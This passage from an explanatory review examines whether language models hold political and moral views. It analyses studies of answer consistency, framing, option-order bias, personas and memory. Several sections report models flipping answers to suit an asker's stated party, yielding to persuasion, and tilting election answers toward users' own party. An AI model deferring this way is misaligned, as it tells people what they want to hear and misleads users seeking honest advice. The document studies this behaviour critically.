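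Ceron and colleagues tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They counted a model's answer as reliable only if it stayed the same when the statement was paraphrased or the answer labels were reordered, reversed when the statement was reversed, and appeared in a clear majority of 30 samples. In their reliable answers, the larger models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. They also supported law and order, a position more common on the right, and had no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases, meaning reliable leanings on particular policies, but not a consistent political worldview.

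The three verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Röttger and colleagues' wording test covered GPT-3.5 and one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Moore and colleagues' favourable verdict applies to models with at least 34 billion. The questions also differed. The Political Compass contains slogans such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", whereas Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving and national parks.

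The choice of measure matters at least as much. If rewording a question lowers the chance of a yes from 0.55 to 0.45, Röttger and colleagues would count this as a contradiction, because they ran the models at temperature 0, where the answer would flip from yes to no. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities, and on their scale this change scores only about 0.04.

That also complicates their comparison with people. A person's answer is either yes or no, so someone who wavered and switched received the full penalty, while a model that wavered just as much received almost none. The same scoring may help explain their surprising finding that models were mostly more consistent before post-training than after, because a model that is close to 50–50 on every wording scores as very consistent.

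Whether the answers or the probabilities matter more depends on the claim. Users read answers, so a switch from yes to no matters to them even if the probabilities barely changed. For a claim about an underlying leaning, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 both show almost no leaning. Ceron and colleagues' filter avoids much of this difficulty, but we can't infer anything about the statements that failed from a leaning found on those that passed.

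### Small edits, retellings and procedures

Later studies separated the kinds of change more carefully. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge them. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

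A surface edit removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as unusually warm weather. A persuasion cue added something like "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". A retelling rewrote the post in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's own language. The researchers also varied the procedure while leaving the story unchanged.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
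|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs not all the same) | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | 10.8% |
| Retelling | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The first row shows how often moral judgments change when the unedited post is repeated, and the other rows need to be compared with it. One judgment in thirteen changes when a mention of the weather is added, but about as many change with repetition alone.

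Retelling the posts clearly changed more verdicts than this background noise would explain, but it is less clear that the retold posts pose the same question. The third-person version changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, and the first-person version changed 21.3 per cent, although the original posts were already in the first person. One first-person rewrite replaced "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" with "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be sensible answers to a slightly different question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly alter how responsible someone appears.

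Moving the same instructions to the system prompt is a purer test, since no reader would think the move bears on who was wrong. GPT-4.1 changed 39 per cent of its verdicts when the instructions moved, and Claude only 11 per cent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than content, but their comparison probably exaggerates the gap. They tested procedures on a sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those are the most stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of less stable verdicts, such as those that nobody was at fault.

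The 55 per cent figure also includes some labelling error. Without instructions the models wrote ordinary advice, which another model then sorted into five verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 of these replies agreed on only 66 per cent, though they agreed on 89 per cent when the choice was simply whether the narrator was to blame.

A verdict was most likely to flip after an edit when the model's repeated answers to the unaltered post already disagreed. Wording therefore seems to matter most where the model was undecided. More deliberation did not remove the problem, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the sample used for the procedure tests.

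### Asking whether someone should or should not

Reversing a statement doesn't always give an exact test of consistency. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a proposal that someone should, or should not, do something. Nobody can coherently agree with both proposals, but a person can coherently reject both if they think the action is allowed but not required.

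In one dilemma, a repairman who cannot afford his daughter's surgery has a chance to rob a store. American commercial models agreed 40 per cent of the time that he should rob it, and disagreed 98 per cent of the time with the statement that he should *not*. Elkins and Chun counted rejecting "should not" as support for the action, so on their scale support rose from 40 to 98 per cent. In four small open models, support across all the dilemmas rose from 24 to 77 per cent, which means those models disagreed with the proposal about three times in four under either wording. That looks like a habit of disagreeing rather than a change of view about the dilemmas.

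Elkins and Chun had people read 198 responses, including the reasoning, and only one response treated the action as permissible but not required. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 responses scored as support did not support the action, and 25 of those 39 argued against it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before they wrote any reasoning, and in 13 per cent of the responses the reasoning contradicted the choice.

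Using the human labels, Elkins and Chun estimated support across all 16 models at 34 per cent for "should" and 26 per cent for "should not". That is a modest fall, whereas the crude scoring showed a very large rise for the small models. The individual reversals still happened, but their size depends on how a researcher interprets a disagreement.

According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models changed their advice depending on which action a question paired with "yes" and which with "no", but human participants showed no such bias.

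### Answer options, typing errors and languages

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still change its answer when the question is reworded. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question ten times. Some questions described a person and asked the model to rate its similarity to that person on a six-point scale. Others presented a practical decision in which two values conflicted. The researchers then paraphrased the questions, added typing errors, and rearranged or relabelled the options.

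Mistral 7B never changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same. After minor changes to the prompt, its ratings matched the originals only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random choice among six options. In this respect it resembles Model B. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every rating question but never on two-way decisions when the prompt stayed the same, so its apparent stability depended on the kind of question. Du and colleagues suspect the number of options is part of the reason.

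Llama 3 8B tended to choose whichever option came second. Its value choices matched the originals only 33 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the content of the two options, but about 87 per cent of the time when they only changed the labels between letters and numbers. An auditor who always listed the options in the same order would have mistaken this tendency for a set of values.

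Du and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The stated confidence did not always reflect how stable the answers were, so asking a model how sure it is can't replace asking the question again.

A model that favours one position in the list of answers can produce a convincing political profile. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picked the first option on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. They therefore reversed the order of the answers, the order of the labels, and both at once, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels the bias and puts such a model at the exact centre. But a score near the centre has several possible explanations, including moderate answers, strong answers that cancel out, and answers that don't depend on the statements.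 The smallest of their eight open models, with 1 billion parameters, was near the centre because its answers pointed in each direction equally often, as random ones would. About 70 per cent of the answers from the largest model in the same family pointed toward the libertarian left.

They tested the models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording, format and other settings for each condition. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the shifts were no larger for Slovenian or Persian than for French or German. A model told to answer as a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language. This suggests that a model has one set of leanings across languages, which translation shifts slightly, rather than a separate political outlook for each language. The Political Compass can only partly test this, though,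 because it uses the same general statements in every language and cannot detect a leaning on an issue specific to Slovenia, for example.

### Existing policies and new ones

In one experiment, a change of framing nearly reversed chatbots' advice. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo wrote policy dilemmas in which a climate measure conflicted with another aim. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one about making wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 per cent. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when asked whether to repeal an existing one, the same chatbot said to keep it.

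The researchers built 24 such scenarios, set the cost at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each plan both as new and as existing. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation. Advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the preference for existing plans.

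It's debatable whether the two framings are the same question. Repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own, and people may have made plans around it, so a sensible adviser might want a better reason to repeal a measure than to not introduce it. That could justify some of the gap, but it is harder to see how it would justify a doubling at the same stated cost.

An average can look like indecision even when the answers follow a principle. Across both framings, the chatbots backed the plans about 52 per cent of the time, but "leave things as they are" predicts their answers better than any view about turbines and birds does. The same could happen with assisted dying. A model might advise one country to keep its law allowing it and another to keep its ban, and its overall support for assisted dying would then depend on how many of the questions described each country. PsyPost reports a related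 bias towards doing nothing in moral advice, which was stronger in models than in people.

### Refusals and replies that give both sides

Many replies to contested questions take no side. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which a model had not chosen one of the listed answers. In 95 per cent, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, often with a phrase such as "As an AI". But it refused to answer in only 6 per cent. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 per cent and argued for just one side in 22 per cent. A model can therefore say that it cannot express an opinion and still argue for one side.

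The way researchers score such replies can make a model appear to lean one way when it rarely takes a side. Suppose a model gives both sides in 80 of its 100 replies about assisted dying, says yes in 14 and says no in 6. A researcher who discards the unclear replies, as Ceron and colleagues did, would report 70 per cent agreement, the same as for Models A, B and C. Researchers therefore have to report the proportion of replies that take a side alongside the split between yes and no. Using another model to sort the replies may not help. Elkins and Chun tried two models as graders, and both tended to classify refusals and expressions of uncertainty as support or opposition.

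If the model gave both sides in all 100 replies, it would get a perfect score on every measure of agreement, but it would have been consistent only in its reticence. Developers can train a model to be reticent on contested subjects, much as a civil service can require its officials not to comment on government policy. An official's repeated refusals to comment don't reveal which side they favour, if any, and the model's replies wouldn't either.

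Researchers use forced choices to get past a model's reticence. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model would not normally take a side, the side it takes when forced to choose is weak evidence of its values. Their objection is even stronger at temperature 0, where a negligible preference for "yes" over "no" makes a model look firmly committed.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real leaning because the answers are cautious. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers to economic statements fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71 to 64 per cent.

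A forced answer is better evidence of a leaning if the model takes the same side when the options are reordered, when the statement is negated, when the choice is forced in a different way and when it writes freely. Models often don't take the same side when they write freely. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva stopped asking for a verdict, the share of replies that put the blame on the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of replies to the unaltered posts gave no verdict. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the form in which people will use them and limiting any claim to that setting. A hospital that uses a model to fill in yes-or-no forms needs to know the model's forced answers, while a patient who types a question in their own words will probably get the less committal ones.

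## Varying the asker, the role and the conversation

Model C answers seven askers that assisted dying should be legal and three that it should not be, regardless of how researchers phrase the question. Real models also change their answers when an asker names a political party. That alone doesn't settle whether they hold views, because an answer can change for good or bad reasons.

### When the asker names a party

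Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they questioned GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could use Wasserstein distance to calculate which party a model's answer was closer to.

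They first asked every question without saying who was asking. They then asked the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, along with the Compass and quiz questions, under six conditions. In one condition, each question came after the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another condition replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

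In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, each model was asked which answer the asker wanted to hear before it gave its own. The table shows the range across the six models for the main test and the average for the follow-up.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans | Model says the asker wants the Democrats' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
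| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker was a conservative Republican. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14 or 15 per cent. On the Political Compass, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to 0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre on that test, at −0.50.

The added sentence contains no argument about any of the questions. The models also did not react this way to every introduction. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, no model's share changed by more than 5 points.

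### Why the two shifts differ in size

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. On average, the answers came 0.081 closer to the asker's own party for the conservative and 0.010 closer for the progressive. The ratio is unstable because the progressive figure is so small. When they ran the test three more times and averaged all four runs, the progressive asker had not brought the answers any closer to Democrats, so there was no shift to divide by. The shift for the conservative asker hardly changed.

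The measure limits how close a model can get to Democrats. A model gives one answer to a question, but Democrats disagree among themselves, so its distance from them can't be zero. If 60 per cent of Democrats choose the first of two options, a model that also chooses it is still 0.4 away. Once a model gives the most common Democratic answer, a progressive asker can't bring it any closer.

The shares in the table have a ceiling too. If we take the midpoint of each range, the share started at 73.5 per cent, so it could rise by at most 26.5 points but fall by up to 73.5. It rose 15.5 points for the progressive asker and fell 45 for the conservative one, which is 58 and 61 per cent of the room available in each direction. This rough calculation suggests that the models accommodated both askers about equally, and that the shift was larger for the conservative because there was more room to move.

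The same pattern appears when researchers assign the political identity to the model instead of the asker. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024), four open models, which already leaned left-libertarian, moved less when told to be left-libertarian than when told to be right-authoritarian. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave seven commercial models strongly worded personas and scored them on scales from 0 to 100. A right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, and a left-wing one moved them 38. Yet the models ended up closer to the left-wing extreme (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11). A researcher who reported only how far the models moved would conclude that they follow right-wing instructions more readily.

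Törnberg and Schimmel used two correlations to reject the idea that training had made the models resist conservative cues. Models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive (−0.79). A ceiling on how far left the answers could go would produce both correlations. But each shift is measured from the starting point, which tends to create such correlations by itself. If all six models had given the conservative identical answers, the ones that started further left would necessarily have moved further. With only six models, the first correlation is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Every model moved a long way right, which is better evidence against resistance than either correlation.

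### Where the default lean comes from

A ceiling explains why the shifts differ in size, but not why the models lean left when nobody has named a party. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the lean is itself sycophancy. On their account, a model infers from a bare multiple-choice question that a researcher is asking, assumes that the researcher wants a left-leaning answer, and supplies one. As evidence, they report that in 75 per cent of cases the models named the Democrats' answer as the one the unnamed asker wanted. When asked to describe the asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94 per cent of 353 responses.

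The alternative is that the models have a real lean but hold it weakly, in the sense that one sentence about the asker is enough to reverse it on many questions. The lean isn't close to 50–50, since the models usually chose the same option on all four runs.

Both explanations predict most of these results. A model with a real lean might well expect a sensible asker to want the answer it favours, so the figure of 75 per cent doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The descriptions of the asker fit poorly with the sycophancy account, because the average political rating was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

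The most useful evidence comes from a smaller test with three askers who had no stated politics: a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" answering a survey, and a retiree who had received a survey in the post. If the lean came mainly from the models guessing that a left-wing academic was asking, it should have shrunk considerably for the retiree. On the 30 most divisive questions, the conservative Republican asker moved the answers 0.47 further from Democrats. The retiree and the ordinary American moved them about 0.03, and the student made no difference. GPT-5 was more sensitive than the other models, and its answers to the ordinary American moved about a fifth of the way to those it gave the conservative.

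Sycophancy could still explain the lean if models expect retirees to want left-leaning answers too, but the follow-up about what askers want did not include these three askers. For now, the results fit better with a real lean that models adjust to suit the asker than with one that comes only from trying to please an imagined auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel's narrower claim, that the usual audit prompt already suggests a particular kind of asker, is well supported. They don't claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

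"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request to answer as a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models already expect askers to want particular answers when no party is named, which is true but doesn't show how models interpret this sentence. Better evidence comes from two conditions in which the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, or the Heritage Foundation, a conservative one. Those introductions can't plausibly be read as instructions to play a part, yet they produced the same pattern with smaller shifts. Role-play may therefore explain some of the large effect, but not all of it.

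### Two variance shares that seem to conflict

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree completely about whether a political score depends on the model or on the context.

Bućan and colleagues wrote 12 political personas, placed each in the system prompt, and added a baseline with no persona. The personas were 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly ("You believe..."). They covered left and right positions on economics and libertarian and authoritarian positions on social questions, each at three strengths. Seven models answered 70 items ten times under each condition, which gave 63,700 responses. The persona explained 88 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 93 per cent on the axis from progress to tradition, while the identity of the model explained 2.5 and 0.7 per cent respectively.

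Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three political questionnaires without assigning a persona. They kept the statements unchanged but introduced them in ten equivalent ways, adapted from wordings used by Röttger and colleagues. Model identity explained between 90 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the scale, and the wording of the introduction explained less than 2 per cent.

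Both results can be right, because a variance share depends on which contexts the researchers include. Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on a scale from left to right, 10 points either side of the middle. Suppose also that there are two contexts, one of which raises both scores by *d* points while the other lowers them by *d*. Then

$$\text{model's share of the variance} = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + d^2}$$

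For the same set of models, *d* might be 1 if the contexts are two polite ways of introducing a questionnaire, and the model's share is then 99 per cent. If the contexts are a socialist and a free-market persona, *d* might be 30, which reduces the share to 10 per cent.

The model's share also depends on how often each context occurs. If 98 conversations in 100 had no persona and the other two had one of each kind, the share would rise from 10 to 85 per cent. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users hear should therefore weight the contexts by how often users meet them, but a company deciding whether its own system prompt could change the model's politics needs the unweighted comparison.

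Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that context accounts for a high share of the variance partly because they chose personas to span the political range. They argue that the low share for models is not a result of design, because a model that refused to adopt personas would have raised it. This is only partly right, since such a model could still have an average position close to those of models that moved left and right with their personas. Its refusal would appear mainly in the *interaction*, the variance due to particular pairings of model and persona. The interaction accounted for 8 per cent of the variance for economics and 5 per cent for progress and tradition, so the models differed more in how they responded to personas than in their average positions.

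The high share for models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study also concerns total scores, not individual answers. Each questionnaire has between 46 and 70 items, and when two answers flip in opposite directions, the total may not change. In Röttger and colleagues' wording test, GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quarter of the compass despite its many contradictions. So a model's total can stay stable even if its answer to a single question, such as one about assisted dying, varies a lot.

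In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, morality and the universe. They asked each question ten times in separate calls and shuffled the options every time. On average, two answers to the same question differed 13 per cent of the time when they came from the same model and 22 per cent of the time when they came from different models. Answers from one model therefore differed more than half as often as answers from two. Claude Opus 5's answers differed least often, at 5 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's most often, at 21 per cent.

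Variance shares can't be compared freely across scales either. Debevc and colleagues calculated that random answers to the Political Compass produce 2.5 times as much variance in the economic score as in the social one. A model that answers partly at random will therefore look less consistent on economics even if it is equally erratic on both.

Another test is to change the questionnaire rather than its introduction. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the scores of 26 models on the three questionnaires, and the economic scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. But the Political Compass's libertarian-authoritarian axis had almost no correlation with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes to authority (0.03) and a strong one with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). A model could therefore get the same "libertarian" score every time without having any particular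 view about authority.

### What memory changes in users' own accounts

Few users introduce themselves as conservative Republicans before asking a question, but a chatbot with a memory may have a good deal of information about them from earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested what effect this has in practice. In the four days up to the midterm elections, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. Two models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether it was personalised.

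Each participant asked ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The two answers with memory off differ only because ChatGPT's output varies from run to run. The difference between an answer with memory on and one with memory off also includes any effect of memory. Subtracting the first difference from the second therefore isolates that effect, which was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

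The answers also moved in a consistent direction, by 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. Memory could produce the difference above just by making the answers more erratic, but that wouldn't explain a consistent shift. The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

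These results are preliminary, and turning memory off does not make users anonymous, since a model can often still see their name and rough location. Still, the effect is tiny compared with the reversals that Törnberg and Schimmel produced. Their models had to choose one listed answer to a divisive question from someone who had just named a party, whereas ChatGPT was writing at length, often about matters of fact such as where candidates stood. A model that flips in an audit therefore may not be telling Republican and Democratic users opposite things every day. Counting yeses and noes would also have missed the change in emphasis.

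### Roles and long conversations

Some answers change more than others when a model takes on a role. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used the 42-question survey described above and an 18-item survey on very general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. They used a one-sentence system prompt to give the model one of four roles: AI agent, philosopher, tax accountant, or an accountant who helped clients evade taxes.

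The first two sentences had no clear effect on the general beliefs, and the two tax roles had small effects. Answers to the longer survey changed more, and the tax evader role changed them most. The philosopher role made models more inclined to say that reality is spiritual, and both accountant roles made them more inclined to put human interests ahead of the rest of nature. The same instruction can therefore change a model's answers on one subject and barely change them on another.

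Conversation had a wider effect than these roles. The researchers had two copies of each of six models exchange 60 messages on any topic, then asked one copy the survey questions with the conversation still in its context. On average, the models then rated the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive. Their answers also favored moral relativism more and mechanical explanations of the world less. The opening instructions alone had some effect, and the conversation added to it. But the result for the longer survey rests on a single conversation per model, so some of the shift may come from that particular conversation rather than from conversation in general.

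This line of research goes back at least to *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), which had 21 models, now old, chat briefly about jokes, chess or grammar before answering a questionnaire about values. The steadiest model ranked its values in a similar order from one topic to the next, with a correlation of 0.84. Several other models' rankings changed far more, although the chats had nothing to do with the questions.

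In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how relevant conversations and reading affect a model's answers. They asked a question, gave the model a task, and asked again. In some tasks, a model from another company debated with it or tried to persuade it over ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. GPT-5 changed 55 per cent of its answers after a debate and 73 per cent after persuasion that used factual information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25 and 27 per cent respectively. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, especially because the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree.

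In other tasks, the model read political works of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online, without anyone trying to persuade it. It then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27 per cent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. After doing research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent. Random variation presumably affected both GPT-5 results about equally, so it can't explain much of the 13.5 per cent. Answers moved toward the politics of the text, and conservative texts generally moved them further. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' progressive starting point, the same ceiling effect as before, since progressive answers have less room to become more progressive.

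### Four reasons for a shift

Changing an answer is compatible with having a view. A person who never changed an answer, whatever anyone said, would seem not to be thinking about the question. Whether a change counts against having a view depends on the reason for it, and four reasons account for most of the shifts described above.

*New evidence* is the most respectable reason for a model to change its answer. If a user tells a model about a study of how assisted dying laws have worked in Oregon, and the model changes its answer, it has done what someone with a belief ought to do. Who is asking can also matter when the request is for advice. One of CITP's questions came from a voter who cared most about the cost of living, and a good adviser would answer that voter differently than a voter who cared most about abortion.

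A shift that follows an argument wasn't necessarily caused by it. If GPT-5 were responding mainly to evidence, persuaders who supplied facts should have done much better than those who used other methods. Supplying facts worked 73 per cent of the time, and pointing to the support of high-status people worked 64 per cent of the time. With DeepSeek V3.1, pointing to high-status support worked slightly more often than supplying facts.

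Geng and colleagues also blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each of ten topics in three conservative works, and 90 per cent of Grok 4's answers still shifted. The 200 sentences alone had the same effect. The removal result makes it hard to believe that Grok was simply weighing the arguments on each topic, although these topics were unusually easy to shift (Grok changed only 27 per cent of its answers overall) and a long conservative book contains general premises that bear on many subjects. Copies of the same model talking freely for 60 messages are a harder case, because they have no new facts to offer each other, yet people sometimes change their minds by thinking aloud.

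Changes in a model's answers under *instructed role-play* don't count for or against the model holding a view. An actor who plays a bigot has not changed their mind, and neither has a model that argues for collective ownership because its system prompt says "You believe...". Nearly all the change that Bućan and colleagues measured came from role-play. It shows what a company can make a model say, but it is poor evidence about what the default assistant would say or whether it holds a view at all. With no persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose the neutral option for 82 per cent of the items, and its answers as a revolutionary or a free-marketeer don't reveal a hidden opinion on them.

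Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under a milder one, so they were not following the personas mechanically. Bućan and colleagues mention limits learned in training as one possible cause. Role-play would be evidence against a model holding a view only if the model kept the role after the instruction was removed, or adopted it without being told to.

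*Tact* affects how a speaker expresses a view. A doctor who supports assisted dying may speak more gently about it to a grieving Catholic family, begin with the risks, or say nothing unless asked. None of this suggests that the doctor lacks an opinion. The shift in emphasis that CITP found could be tact, although favouring a user's own party in small ways on every question is not obviously tactful. A doctor who told the family that assisted dying should be illegal would be going beyond tact, and would either be lying or have no settled view.

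*Deference* means adopting the asker's opinion because it is the asker's. This is sometimes reasonable, as when a patient accepts a pharmacist's opinion about a dose. But the asker's party is hardly evidence about whether a tax cut will work or the death penalty is just. If a model reverses its answer after learning only the asker's party, a tendency to agree with the asker predicts its answers better than a view on the subject does. Of the four reasons, deference counts most clearly against holding a view.

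"Sycophancy" describes behaviour and covers both deference and excessive tact. Representationalists would add that a deferential model may still have a belief it doesn't express, but its answers give no reason to think so.

### Which reason explains Model C

In the invented example, Model C isn't told to play a role and is given no information except who is asking. Suppose the three people who get a no are a priest, a campaigner against assisted dying, and a man who says he votes conservative. Their identities provide no new evidence about whether the law should change, so evidence probably doesn't explain why the answers differ. Instructed role-play probably doesn't either, unless the introductions are worded so ambiguously that they sound like instructions.

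Tact is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers allowed only yes or no answers. A tactful respondent might have preferred to tell the priest that people disagree. The researchers should let Model C answer the same ten people in its own words. If it tells the priest that it sees the case for legalisation but understands the objections, the forced choice partly explains the flat no. If it argues at length that assisted dying should remain a crime, tact is no longer a plausible explanation.

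Researchers could also separate who the asker is from what the asker wants. For example, a priest might mention that he supports legalisation, or a conservative voter might ask for the strongest challenge to his own opinion. Answers that follow what each person seems to want would show deference. If Model C still answers no to every priest, it is responding to something else about priests, which the researchers would need to identify.

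Either way, the figure of 70 per cent reflects the researchers' choice of askers. With five supporters and five opponents, a model that agreed with everyone would have scored 50 per cent. To find out whether Model C has a lean of its own, the researchers need askers whose preferred answer is hard to guess, such as the student, the retiree and somebody who gives no introduction. If the model says yes to all of them, it leans toward legalisation but abandons that lean for certain people, much as Törnberg and Schimmel's models seem to do. If its answers to them are split, they show no sign of a lean.

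## Testing whether one belief explains the answers

Suppose Model A does have a credence about assisted dying. Its 70 yeses in 100 answers still don't show what that credence is. With a credence of 0.7, a model that always picks the likelier side would agree 100 times in 100, and one that answers in proportion to its credence would agree 70 times. Many other rules lie between these two, and a simple formula covers them:

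$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{agree}) = b \times \text{logit}(\text{credence})$$

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *b* measures how sharply the answers respond to the credence.

| *b* | How often a model with a credence of 0.7 agrees | Credence of a model that agrees 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.54 |

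If *b* is 5, a model that agrees 70 times in 100 is barely on the yes side. Temperature partly determines *b*, since halving the temperature doubles *b* for a one-word answer.

The formula also assumes that the model tips from no to yes at a credence of 0.5. A cautious model might tip at 0.9. With *b* at 5 and a credence of 0.91, it would agree 70 per cent of the time, just as a model with a credence of 0.54 would if it tipped at 0.5. Repeating the question doesn't help, because it still gives only one frequency, which can't determine the credence, the sharpness and the tipping point together. Researchers need different questions whose answers should all depend on the same credence.

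### Sixteen questions about one patient

Interpretationists attribute a belief to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that would explain several observed answers.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case described a real patient, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was a transcript from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case described a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

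For every case, each model answered 16 prompts at a temperature of 1. The kidney prompts were of these kinds:

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | Give a number, pick a range, or choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Say whether to screen the patient |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3% |
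| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |
| Costs of error | 4 | Decide, given that missing a sick patient costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy one |

The last three kinds are the same problem in different forms. If the probability of disease is *p*, accepting the bet gains *pr* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). An *r* of 2 matches a threshold of 33.3 per cent, and an *r* of 19 matches one of 5 per cent. The penalties for error lead to the same thresholds.

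The statistical model gives each case a latent number *z* between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt *j*, the chance of a yes is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

This is the earlier formula with a movable tipping point. Each prompt has its own sharpness, *β_j*, and its own tipping point, which depends on both *α_j* and *β_j*. When a language model states a probability as a number, that number scatters around *z* in the statistical model, which fixes the scale.

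The restrictions on this formula make *z* resemble a belief. Without them, a single number could explain any sixteen answers, because its first sixteen digits could list them. Because *β_j* must be positive, a higher *z* must make the model more likely to screen the patient and to take the bet, on every prompt. The answers must also be independent of each other once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for everything that links them.

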